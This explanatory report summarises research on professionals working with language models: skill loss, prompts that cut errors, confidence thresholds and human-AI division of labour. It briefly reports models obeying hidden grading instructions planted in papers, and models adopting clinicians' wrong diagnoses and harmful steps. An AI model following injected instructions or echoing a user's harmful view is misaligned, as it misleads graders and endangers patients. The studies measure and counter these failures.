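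Forgetting may explain part of the loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with the model finished one task in about half the time taken by those without it. Two days later, 12 of the 29 students who had used the model could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 who had not. Someone who cannot remember their own code will find it harder to notice when a later change breaks it.

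Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance improved results at first but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students who studied with AI did better on a test without it. One session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the test rules, and excluding them reduced the estimated benefit to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

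Older tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a model can also take over decisions that a calculator leaves to the user, such as what to calculate and why.

No trial has yet followed experienced lawyers, doctors or programmers through several years of work with language models. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers through their practice records from 2018 to 2025. The records are observational, but they fit an account in which some programmers use AI to support their practice, others use it to replace practice, and contests that forbid AI tend to admit those who practise. The two groups' work can look the same when they have AI assistance, so an employer who wants to know whether staff could still catch a model's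 errors would have to test them periodically without the model.

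## Which prompting practices reduce errors?

A prompt can reduce errors by supplying facts the model lacks, making it easier for the model to decline to answer, or leaving out the user's opinion. None of these practices makes a model reliable, and the ones that remove the most wrong answers usually remove some right ones too. Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

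### Stating the task and supplying the documents

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without giving any context. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude suggested an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked which field the term came from.

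A professional can prevent some of these guesses by stating the task, the intended reader and the constraints, such as the relevant country and date. A useful line to add is "If you need a fact that I have not given you, ask for it before you answer."

There is little evidence that fuller instructions make a model more accurate. In the first GPT-4 diagnosis trial, physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short searches. But full instructions guard against a correct answer to the wrong question. This will still matter as models improve, because no model can determine which country's law applies to a client the user has not described.

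When the answer depends on a document, the user can attach it and write:

> Answer only from the attached documents. For each claim, copy the sentence that supports it and give its page or clause number. If the documents do not settle the point, write "not found".

When the user supplies a source document and asks the model to quote it, the model can work from the text instead of reproducing it from training. The user can also search the document for each quotation, which exposes invented ones in seconds. The user still has to read the real quotations, since the dermatologists who used CORA were most easily misled when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it. The law students' trial supports using retrieved sources but did not test the instruction to quote.

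It is better to attach only the relevant files, since the models in Sánchez's test were less accurate when they had to search a full folder. Checking that the files opened also helps, because models sometimes invent the contents of a missing attachment.

A document from someone else may contain hidden instructions to the model. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers with such instructions. The instructions had almost no effect on most leading models, but Gemini 3 Pro was sometimes vulnerable, and the older GPT-4o mini raised its grades by nearly 20 points on average. Even the models that did not follow the instructions almost never mentioned them.

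### Allowing "I don't know"

Models guess partly because the usual tests give no credit for declining to answer. The simplest remedy is to add "If you are not sure, say 'I don't know'" to the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction on factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They also tested a longer prompt, in which they asked the model for its confidence and told it that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The longer prompt also included a few principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

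| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% |
| | Permission to decline | 29% | 22% |
| | Longer prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% |
| | Permission to decline | 70% | 33% |
| | Longer prompt | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% |
| | Permission to decline | 0.2% | 12% |
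| | Longer prompt | 45% | 52% |

When a model declined to answer, the researchers then made it guess to see what it had withheld. With simple permission to decline, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its errors but also 53% of its right answers. With the longer prompt, those figures fell to 64% and 19%. A lawyer who will look up every declined question may prefer simple permission, but someone without time for that would lose many useful answers. The small Llama model declined almost everything, so it is worth trying the line first on a few questions with known answers.

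Zong and colleagues found that rewarding GPT-5 mini for saying "I don't know" reduced errors more than threatening a penalty. Making the reward a hundred times larger lowered the share of its answers that were wrong to about 29%, while making the penalty a hundred times larger left that share at about 42%.

Some newer models already decline to answer often, and a careless prompt can make them guess instead. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined 63% of a set of difficult factual questions when the prompt contained only the question. It declined only 1.5% when the prompt said that only right answers earned credit. Its right answers rose from 16% to 22% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%. "Just give me your best guess" is therefore a poor instruction unless the user wants a guess.

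### Setting a confidence threshold

Permission to decline does not tell the model how sure it should be before it answers. The threshold t that Kalai and colleagues proposed does, by making a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

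Multiplying this by (1 − t) leaves p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.6 |

A prompt with this threshold might read:

> Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "I don't know" earns 0.

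The confidence threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even threshold is L/(1 + L). For example, if L is 9, the threshold is 90%.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested an equivalent wording, which gives credit for declining, on 4,326 factual questions. The scores below are per 100 questions and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

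| Model | Scoring rule not stated | Scoring rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the rule helped all four models. They declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

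Other tests found that models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Eight other open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, also responded little to the threshold.

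In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then filtered the answers themselves, counting one only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. This improved every model's score on a very hard exam. GPT-5-mini's average under heavy penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where declining everything scores 0.

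These results favour leaving the decision to the user, who can ask for an answer and the probability that it is right, then look up anything below the threshold. In Zong and colleagues' test, asking for confidence also kept GPT-5 mini from declining too much. It answered 56% of the questions with that request and only 25% without it. People who find percentages awkward can use the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which shows the model its previous answer and has it choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

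A model's stated confidence of 90% may still be much too high, so it is safer to use the number to decide what to check first than to decide what to skip. Future models may follow confidence targets better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an attempt to train a single model to follow any target the user states, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

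### Asking again and checking each claim

Invented answers often vary from one attempt to the next, so a user can ask the same question in two new conversations and compare the replies. Kalai and colleagues automated this. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first one counted, and if not, the model declined. The error rates here follow from the scores they report:

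| Model | Right: one answer | Right: two must agree | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost 7 right ones. For all four models, this trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true of most professional work. A professional can also avoid losing the right answers by looking something up when there is a disagreement.

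A model that gives the same answer twice may still be wrong. When GPT-5's two answers agreed, about a quarter were wrong, as were more than a third for Claude Opus 4.5. These were hard questions without supplied documents, so the error rate should be lower in ordinary work. A model from another company may catch some of the errors that the first model repeats, as Tan and colleagues found with older models.

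For a long answer, the user can copy its factual claims into a new conversation and write:

> For each statement below, say whether the attached source supports it, contradicts it or does not settle it. Quote the passage you rely on.

The user should have the model check the claims in a new conversation, because its earlier answer would influence a check in the original one. The user should also leave out who wrote the claims and which verdict they hope for.

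Moon tested a simpler form of this check, asking small models in a new chat whether their own short answers were correct. The unadjusted ratings were too generous, and accepting every answer rated above 75% gave a worse result than declining every answer. The ratings became more useful after Moon compared them with known answers and adjusted the scale. On average, the adjusted check accepted 17% of the answers, and 82% of those were right. But an adjustment made on one set of questions could fail on another. A separate check by the same model can therefore help to find doubtful claims, but confirming any claim still requires checking the source.

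### How the asker's own view changes the answer

A model may repeat a theory that a professional mentions as if it were its own conclusion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, using various reasoning settings. Each version analysed the cases once on its own and once after seeing a clinician's suggested diagnoses and next steps. The researchers instructed it to do its own analysis both times.

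When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by severity. Of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both with high reasoning. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little. But the newer models were clearly harder to mislead than GPT-4o.

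The same question can invite agreement or leave the answer open:

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| A 58-year-old man has had chest pain after meals for two weeks. I think it's reflux. Which drug should I start? | A 58-year-old man has had chest pain after meals for two weeks. His examination and test results are below. List the possible causes in order of likelihood. Which dangerous ones should I rule out first, and how? |

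The leading version assumes the diagnosis is reflux, so a model that answers it as asked will discuss reflux drugs and may never mention the heart. If the user has already given an opinion, the neutral version is best asked in a new conversation.

Users sometimes need to include their own reasoning, for instance to have it criticised. Lopez and colleagues found that opening the prompt with a line such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" reduced the harm from misleading input without losing the benefit of good input. They tested the line on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both alone and combined with one that described the user as an inexperienced clinician. All three models recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of misleading input. Across these prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24% to about 1%. The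 prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Another safeguard was to run the model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 versions, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the clinicians' helpful steps. Twenty runs are impractical by hand, but a hospital's software could do them automatically.

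A user can also ask for the case against an answer:

> Give the strongest evidence against this conclusion. Which fact, if true, would change it?

Asking the model for counterarguments directs it to evidence it may have left out. But a model can produce arguments against right answers as well as wrong ones, so users should not treat a changed answer as proof that the first was wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond when a clinician argues with them. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer less often in both cases, accepting the right diagnosis about 27% of the time and the wrong one about 6%. The study tested arguments from a clinician, not requests for counterarguments, so it is only indirect evidence about this prompt. The prompt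 is probably most useful for producing a list of facts that the user can check.

### Practices that do little or make answers worse

Many guides, including some from the AI companies, recommend giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist". Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of this advice on six models with graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Roles with little knowledge, such as a young child, often reduced accuracy. The test measured accuracy, so a role may still be convenient for setting the tone of a letter.

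*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable benefit from threatening models or offering them tips. The researchers tried lines such as "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!" and offers of up to a trillion dollars, asking five models each question 25 times under every condition. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by about ten points, but this was an isolated result. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the model discussed the email instead of answering the question.

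Scores on individual questions changed far more than the averages, rising by as much as 36 points or falling by as much as 35, and the researchers could not predict which would rise or fall. A single better answer is therefore very weak evidence that a prompting trick works.

Telling a model to "think step by step" helped older models, but *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved reasoning models' answers only marginally and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more.

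For a current model, the reasoning setting probably matters more than the wording of the prompt. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs without reasoning and in up to 82.5% with it. Reasoning also made the model less likely to follow a misleading clinician, but also less likely to follow one who was right.

Asking for a very short answer can remove expressions of uncertainty along with the padding. In Moon's tests, a line asking for brevity cut the share of questions that small models declined from 20% to 9%. Moon also trained one model to decline when its confidence was low. At a threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but when the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. Larger models may not react so strongly. Since long explanations can make readers too confident, a sensible compromise is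 to ask for a short answer that still includes sources and any uncertainty.

### One question, from a poor prompt to a checked answer

In this invented example, a lawyer's client wants to leave a software contract that ends on 28 February 2027. The contract renews for a year unless one side gives at least 90 days' notice. On 5 December 2026, the lawyer types:

> You are a world-class contract lawyer. My client's contract ends on 28 February and needs 90 days' notice. They emailed the supplier on 27 November, so they cancelled in time, didn't they? Keep it short.

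The role adds nothing, the question suggests its own answer and the contract is missing. A model could reasonably reply that 27 November is 93 days before the end date, so the client was in time. The count is correct, but the contract may have other conditions. The lawyer starts a new conversation, attaches the contract, its amendments and the email, and writes:

> English law governs the attached contract. The client sent the attached email on 27 November 2026. Has the contract renewed, or will it end on 28 February 2027? I need a one-page note for a partner who has not read the contract. Use only the attached documents. For each step, copy the sentence you rely on and give its clause number. If the documents do not settle a point, write "not found". Give the probability that your conclusion is right.

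Suppose the model replies that the contract has renewed, with 85% confidence. It quotes clause 14 on the 90 days and clause 21, under which notice must arrive by courier. The lawyer then checks the answer:

1. A search of the contract finds both quotations, and the lawyer reads the clauses around them.
2. A calendar shows that the last day for notice was 30 November, so the client cannot simply send a new one.
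3. In another new conversation, the lawyer attaches the same documents and asks which provisions govern how a party gives notice, without mentioning the first answer. The model lists clause 21 and a 2025 amendment that allows notice by email.
4. The lawyer asks for the strongest case that the email was valid. The model relies on the amendment, so the lawyer opens it and finds that it allows email only to the supplier's legal department. The client had written to an account manager.

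The first answer reached a plausible conclusion for the wrong reason. The contract allowed email, but this message went to the wrong address. The documents don't settle whether English law would excuse the mistake if the supplier read the message anyway. The lawyer researches that point in a legal database and opens every case before relying on it. The note to the partner says the email did not meet the contract's terms, quotes the amendment and treats the effect of the wrong address as a separate legal question.

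## Which ways of dividing the work make the pair stronger?

A pair's performance depends on who does which part of the work, who makes the final decision, and how good the model's answers are. Combining independent answers by a fixed rule has beaten either partner alone in several studies, but it did not do so on a large set of harder tasks. In an experiment on ordering inventory, people who edited a model's decisions did better than either people or the model alone. They soon saw the results of each decision.

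| Arrangement | How a doctor might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person edits the model's answer | The model drafts a diagnosis and the doctor corrects it | The draft influences the doctor |
| Both answer independently and a rule combines the answers | Each lists possible diagnoses and software merges the lists | Somebody has to fit the rule to past cases |
| Each does the parts it does better | The doctor examines the patient and the model searches the guidelines | Somebody has to know who is better at what |
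| The person steps in only where the model is unsure | The doctor sees only the cases on which the model reports low confidence | Confident errors never reach the doctor |

### Combining independent answers

If neither partner sees the other's answer first, neither can copy the other's mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, many of them ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

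Software matched different names for the same disease and then scored every diagnosis. Each source contributed its weight divided by the rank it gave the diagnosis:

score = sum of (source's weight / rank in that source's list)

The researchers set the weights from each source's accuracy on a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. In an invented example, a patient has chest pain and is short of breath. The doctor has a weight of 0.4 and the model 0.5.

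| Diagnosis | Doctor's rank | Model's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 2 | 0.4/1 + 0.5/2 = 0.65 |
| Heart attack | – | 1 | 0.5/1 = 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | – | 0.4/2 = 0.20 |
| Pericarditis | – | 3 | 0.5/3 = 0.17 |

Pulmonary embolism comes first, although the model has more weight and ranked heart attack higher. If the model had not listed embolism, it would have scored 0.40 and come second. A second doctor who also ranked embolism first would then have raised its score to 0.80 and put it back in first place. Wrong diagnoses get points from more than one source less often, because people and models tend to make different mistakes.

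One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, a physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians therefore helped more than adding another physician.

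These results come from merging answers after the fact, so they don't show whether a doctor who saw the merged list would follow it. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in a clinic, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones. They suggest a cheaper version in which a clinic asks a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

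A rule can also use each partner's confidence in the particular case. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used data from 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models. Each had to tell the real summary of a study from a copy with altered results. The rule estimates the probability p that the first version is the real one:

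p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + h × x_human + m × x_model))

Each x is that partner's confidence, positive if it chose the first version and negative if it chose the second. The numbers b, h and m come from fitting the formula to other cases.

Suppose b = 0, h = 1.5 and m = 2.5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The expert chooses the first version with confidence 0.9, and the model chooses the second with confidence 0.3. The sum is 1.35 − 0.75 = 0.60, so p is 65% and the pair follows the expert. If the model's confidence were 0.8, the sum would be −0.65, p would be 34% and the pair would follow the model.

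The neuroscientists were less accurate than the models, yet adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. When Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence from the formula, adding a person no longer reliably helped. The neuroscientists' confidence was useful because it tracked their accuracy, which was 82% when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low.

The researchers avoided the strongest models because a person might have nothing to add to a far better model. Their result shows that a person who is somewhat weaker than a model can still help it, but not that the same neuroscientists could help a leading 2026 model.

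### A harder test

Shi and colleagues tried to combine people and models on tasks that resemble checking an AI system's work. The 3,957 items, drawn from eight datasets, involved judging whether a statement was true, whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements, and took the most common answer among three people for each item.

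People working without help were right on 62.5% of items and the model, Claude Sonnet, on 65.3%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the person or the model had it would have reached 78.0%. Pairing the model with a second model would have helped less than pairing it with a person, because the errors of the two models tested were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41).

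The pairs achieved almost none of this potential gain. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, partners and measure of confidence, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they counted only the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the stronger partner.

The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 (guessing scores 0.5), and agreement among the three people scored only 0.64. Adjusting the confidence scores to match average accuracy did not fix this, because scores can be well calibrated and still not identify individual errors.

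Shi and colleagues also tried helping people before they answered, which is closer to editing a model's work. In one version, Claude Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| People's accuracy | Three suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
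| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Even someone who always picked the best of the three suggested answers could have reached only about 72%, down from 78%.

Offering people alternative answers did not make them choose carefully. On a lie detection test, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

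The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers did not assign people to conditions in a way that isolates the effect of help, and because on some factual questions the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping. The participants were not specialists, and specialists might have kept more of their own correct answers.

### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

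A firm could save its experts' time by accepting a model's confident answers and sending the experts only the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in May, before Shi and colleagues' study, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They used GPT-5-mini, more than 420 online participants and 1,886 questions on subjects from science to deception.

On the questions held back for testing, people were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rule for passing questions to people reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions out of 952, and the researchers acknowledge that their study was much too small to confirm it. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached just under 78%.

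The researchers then selected the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance.

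Sending experts only the cases the model is unsure about also leaves its confident errors uncorrected. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so the rule could not identify the cases where people were needed. A firm that uses this arrangement could also have its experts check a random sample of the confident answers, which would at least show how often those answers are wrong.

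### Dividing the task into parts

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into about nine subtasks and hand people the ones it was less than 80% sure about. On the doubtful questions, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science questions. Both figures are based on few questions.

Letting the model divide the work made no difference on the deception questions because its subtasks didn't address deception. When the material was a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to use their judgement on that point. A lawyer who lets a model divide up a contract review runs a similar risk, since nobody may examine an issue that none of the subtasks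 covers.

Dividing the work by known strengths may be safer. In the same study, people were better at noticing manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues later had a model use such patterns to decide whose answer to take. This method kept more of people's corrections than a rule based on how consistently the model answered, but it also overrode more of the model's right answers.

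*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses programming tasks designed to need both human reasoning and a model's speed. Models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, and people alone passed 18.89%. People working with a model passed 31.11%, according to Paper Notes' summary, *CentaurEval*. This is clear synergy, but the researchers built the tasks to be very hard for either partner alone, so the result cannot show how much of a programmer's ordinary work is like that.

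### People who improved a model's decisions

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success for the simplest arrangement, in which a person edits the model's answer. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a computer game based on real sales data, deciding how much stock to order in each period. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs.

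Optimisation software calculated an order quantity from past demand. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, received that quantity, the product description and the date, and could change the quantity. Participants played up to three products, each under a different arrangement.

| Who decided | Score based on profit |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the software's figure | 0.466 |
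| Model, after seeing the software's figure | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the software's figure and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

The three together scored about 10% more than the best alternative. The experiment had no group of people working without the software, so "human alone" here means a person using this kind of calculator, as is common in the business.

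The software and the model also complemented each other. On 1,320 simulated problems, with no people involved, the software scored 0.445, the model 0.494, and the model given the software's recommendation 0.538. The model could use the fact that swimwear sells in summer, which the software's formula left out. But when demand varied purely at random, the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend, and the software alone did better.

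Participants helped in much the same way as the model, by reacting to sudden changes in demand and taking account of the season. Some orders for one product never arrived, but the software kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes missed this, and participants ordered more than it recommended.

Baek and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which compares each person's result with the model's score or the person's own score without the model, whichever is higher. On average, only one of the three products showed a clear gain. The researchers could not observe the same person working on the same product with and without the model, but they calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, must have done better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

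Editing helped here, whereas suggestions made Shi and colleagues' participants worse at catching errors. A likely reason is that the game gave quick feedback. After each order, participants saw the demand and the stock left over, so they could notice that the model had overlooked something and correct it in the next period. Shi and colleagues' participants judged separate questions, where one answer gave them little information about the next. Similar ability between people and models cannot fully explain why editing helped, because the two were also close in Shi and colleagues' study.

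The kind of answer may also have mattered. Someone who half trusts a recommendation to order 100 units can order 120 instead, but they have to either accept or reject a verdict of "safe". Both explanations fit Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback may help people learn when to rely on AI, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

Results also depended on how much control the person had. People who gave the model occasional guidance did no better than the model working alone, and clearly worse than people who made each decision with its help. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way to give instructions could change this.

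### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Professionals organise the work in very different ways when they are free to choose. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes 244 consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found three styles. They use "centaur" more narrowly than its general sense of a person and a model working together.

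| Style | Share of consultants | How they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Worked with the model on every part, questioning and refining its output | Persuasive memos, less accurate than centaurs |
| Centaur | 14% | Led the analysis and used the model for chosen tasks | Most accurate, with persuasive memos |
| Self-automator | 27% | Handed over the whole job and changed little | Less accurate than centaurs, with less persuasive memos |

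Cyborgs often followed the advice in prompting guides, such as asking the model to check its own work. Sometimes the model's reply justified a wrong answer in such confident terms that they accepted it. Centaurs were less exposed to this problem because they did the main analysis themselves.

The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may already have been better analysts. Only about 34 people worked as centaurs. Candelon and colleagues also argue that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned to use AI, and self-automators gained neither skill. That is plausible, but one task cannot establish how skills develop over a career.

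Self-automators choose to let the model lead, but other workers may have to follow it. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for someone who has to assist a machine, such as a delivery driver whose work an automated system directs and monitors. A radiologist who must approve a model's readings at a pace set by the model would be in the same position. The radiologist is nominally reviewing the model's work, but a reviewer with too little time to examine each scan will catch few of the model's errors, and the hospital may still blame the reviewer for those that get through.

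### The best worker may not be the best helper

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a firm that wants a model to assist its staff should choose the one that does the job best alone. On seven realistic work tasks, models either produced the finished work or wrote advice for a weaker "worker", which then produced it. A panel of models compared the results without knowing which model had helped.

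On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the one that gave the best advice. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any model. On average across all the tasks, only one model's advice improved the worker's performance.

The worker in this test was another model, and models also judged the results. A professional can ask what a piece of advice means or recognise that it does not suit the client, so the ranking of helpers could be quite different for people. A law firm choosing between two models would learn more by having some of its own lawyers use each one on the same kind of task and comparing the finished work.

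## What happened where machines pulled ahead?

Chess has the longest record of what happens to a human-computer pair as the computer improves. In 2005, teams of people and chess programs (engines) clearly outplayed engines alone, but by 2017 the teams had no measurable lead. In forecasting, AI caught up with professionals in 2026. People still guided the work behind several of that year's major mathematical proofs, but in some cases a computer had taken over the checking.

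### Equal help for unequal players

Kasparov's 1998 match in León against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov suggests that giving both players a computer can narrow a gap in skill. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 when each had a computer. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed the draw to the machine cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match could not test whether a pair beats a machine, because no machine played alone.

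Ten games are too few to prove much, and the players had little time to consult their computers. But the result resembles those of the experiments in which a model helped weaker consultants and law students most.

### Did two amateurs beat Hydra?

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which entrants could use any help, including engines, books and grandmasters. The winners, entered as ZackS, were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, and describes some of the grandmasters in the event as 1,000 points stronger.

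Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 1,000 points gives 0.997, so without computers an amateur that far behind a grandmaster could expect about three points from a thousand games.

Kasparov did not write that the two amateurs played Hydra, a chess supercomputer from Abu Dhabi, although people often say they beat it. His essay may have encouraged the story. In it, he wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, and then that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone.

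ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists the results of the eight-round main stage. ZackS, a team of amateurs, came first with 6.5 points. A 16-processor Hydra playing without human help scored 3.5. A 32-processor Hydra with some human help scored 4, but its operators had installed a new and not fully tested version two days before the tournament began. Both machines were eliminated at this stage. ZackS finished well ahead of them, but the list doesn't show who played whom, so it can't establish whether ZackS played or beat either one. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5.

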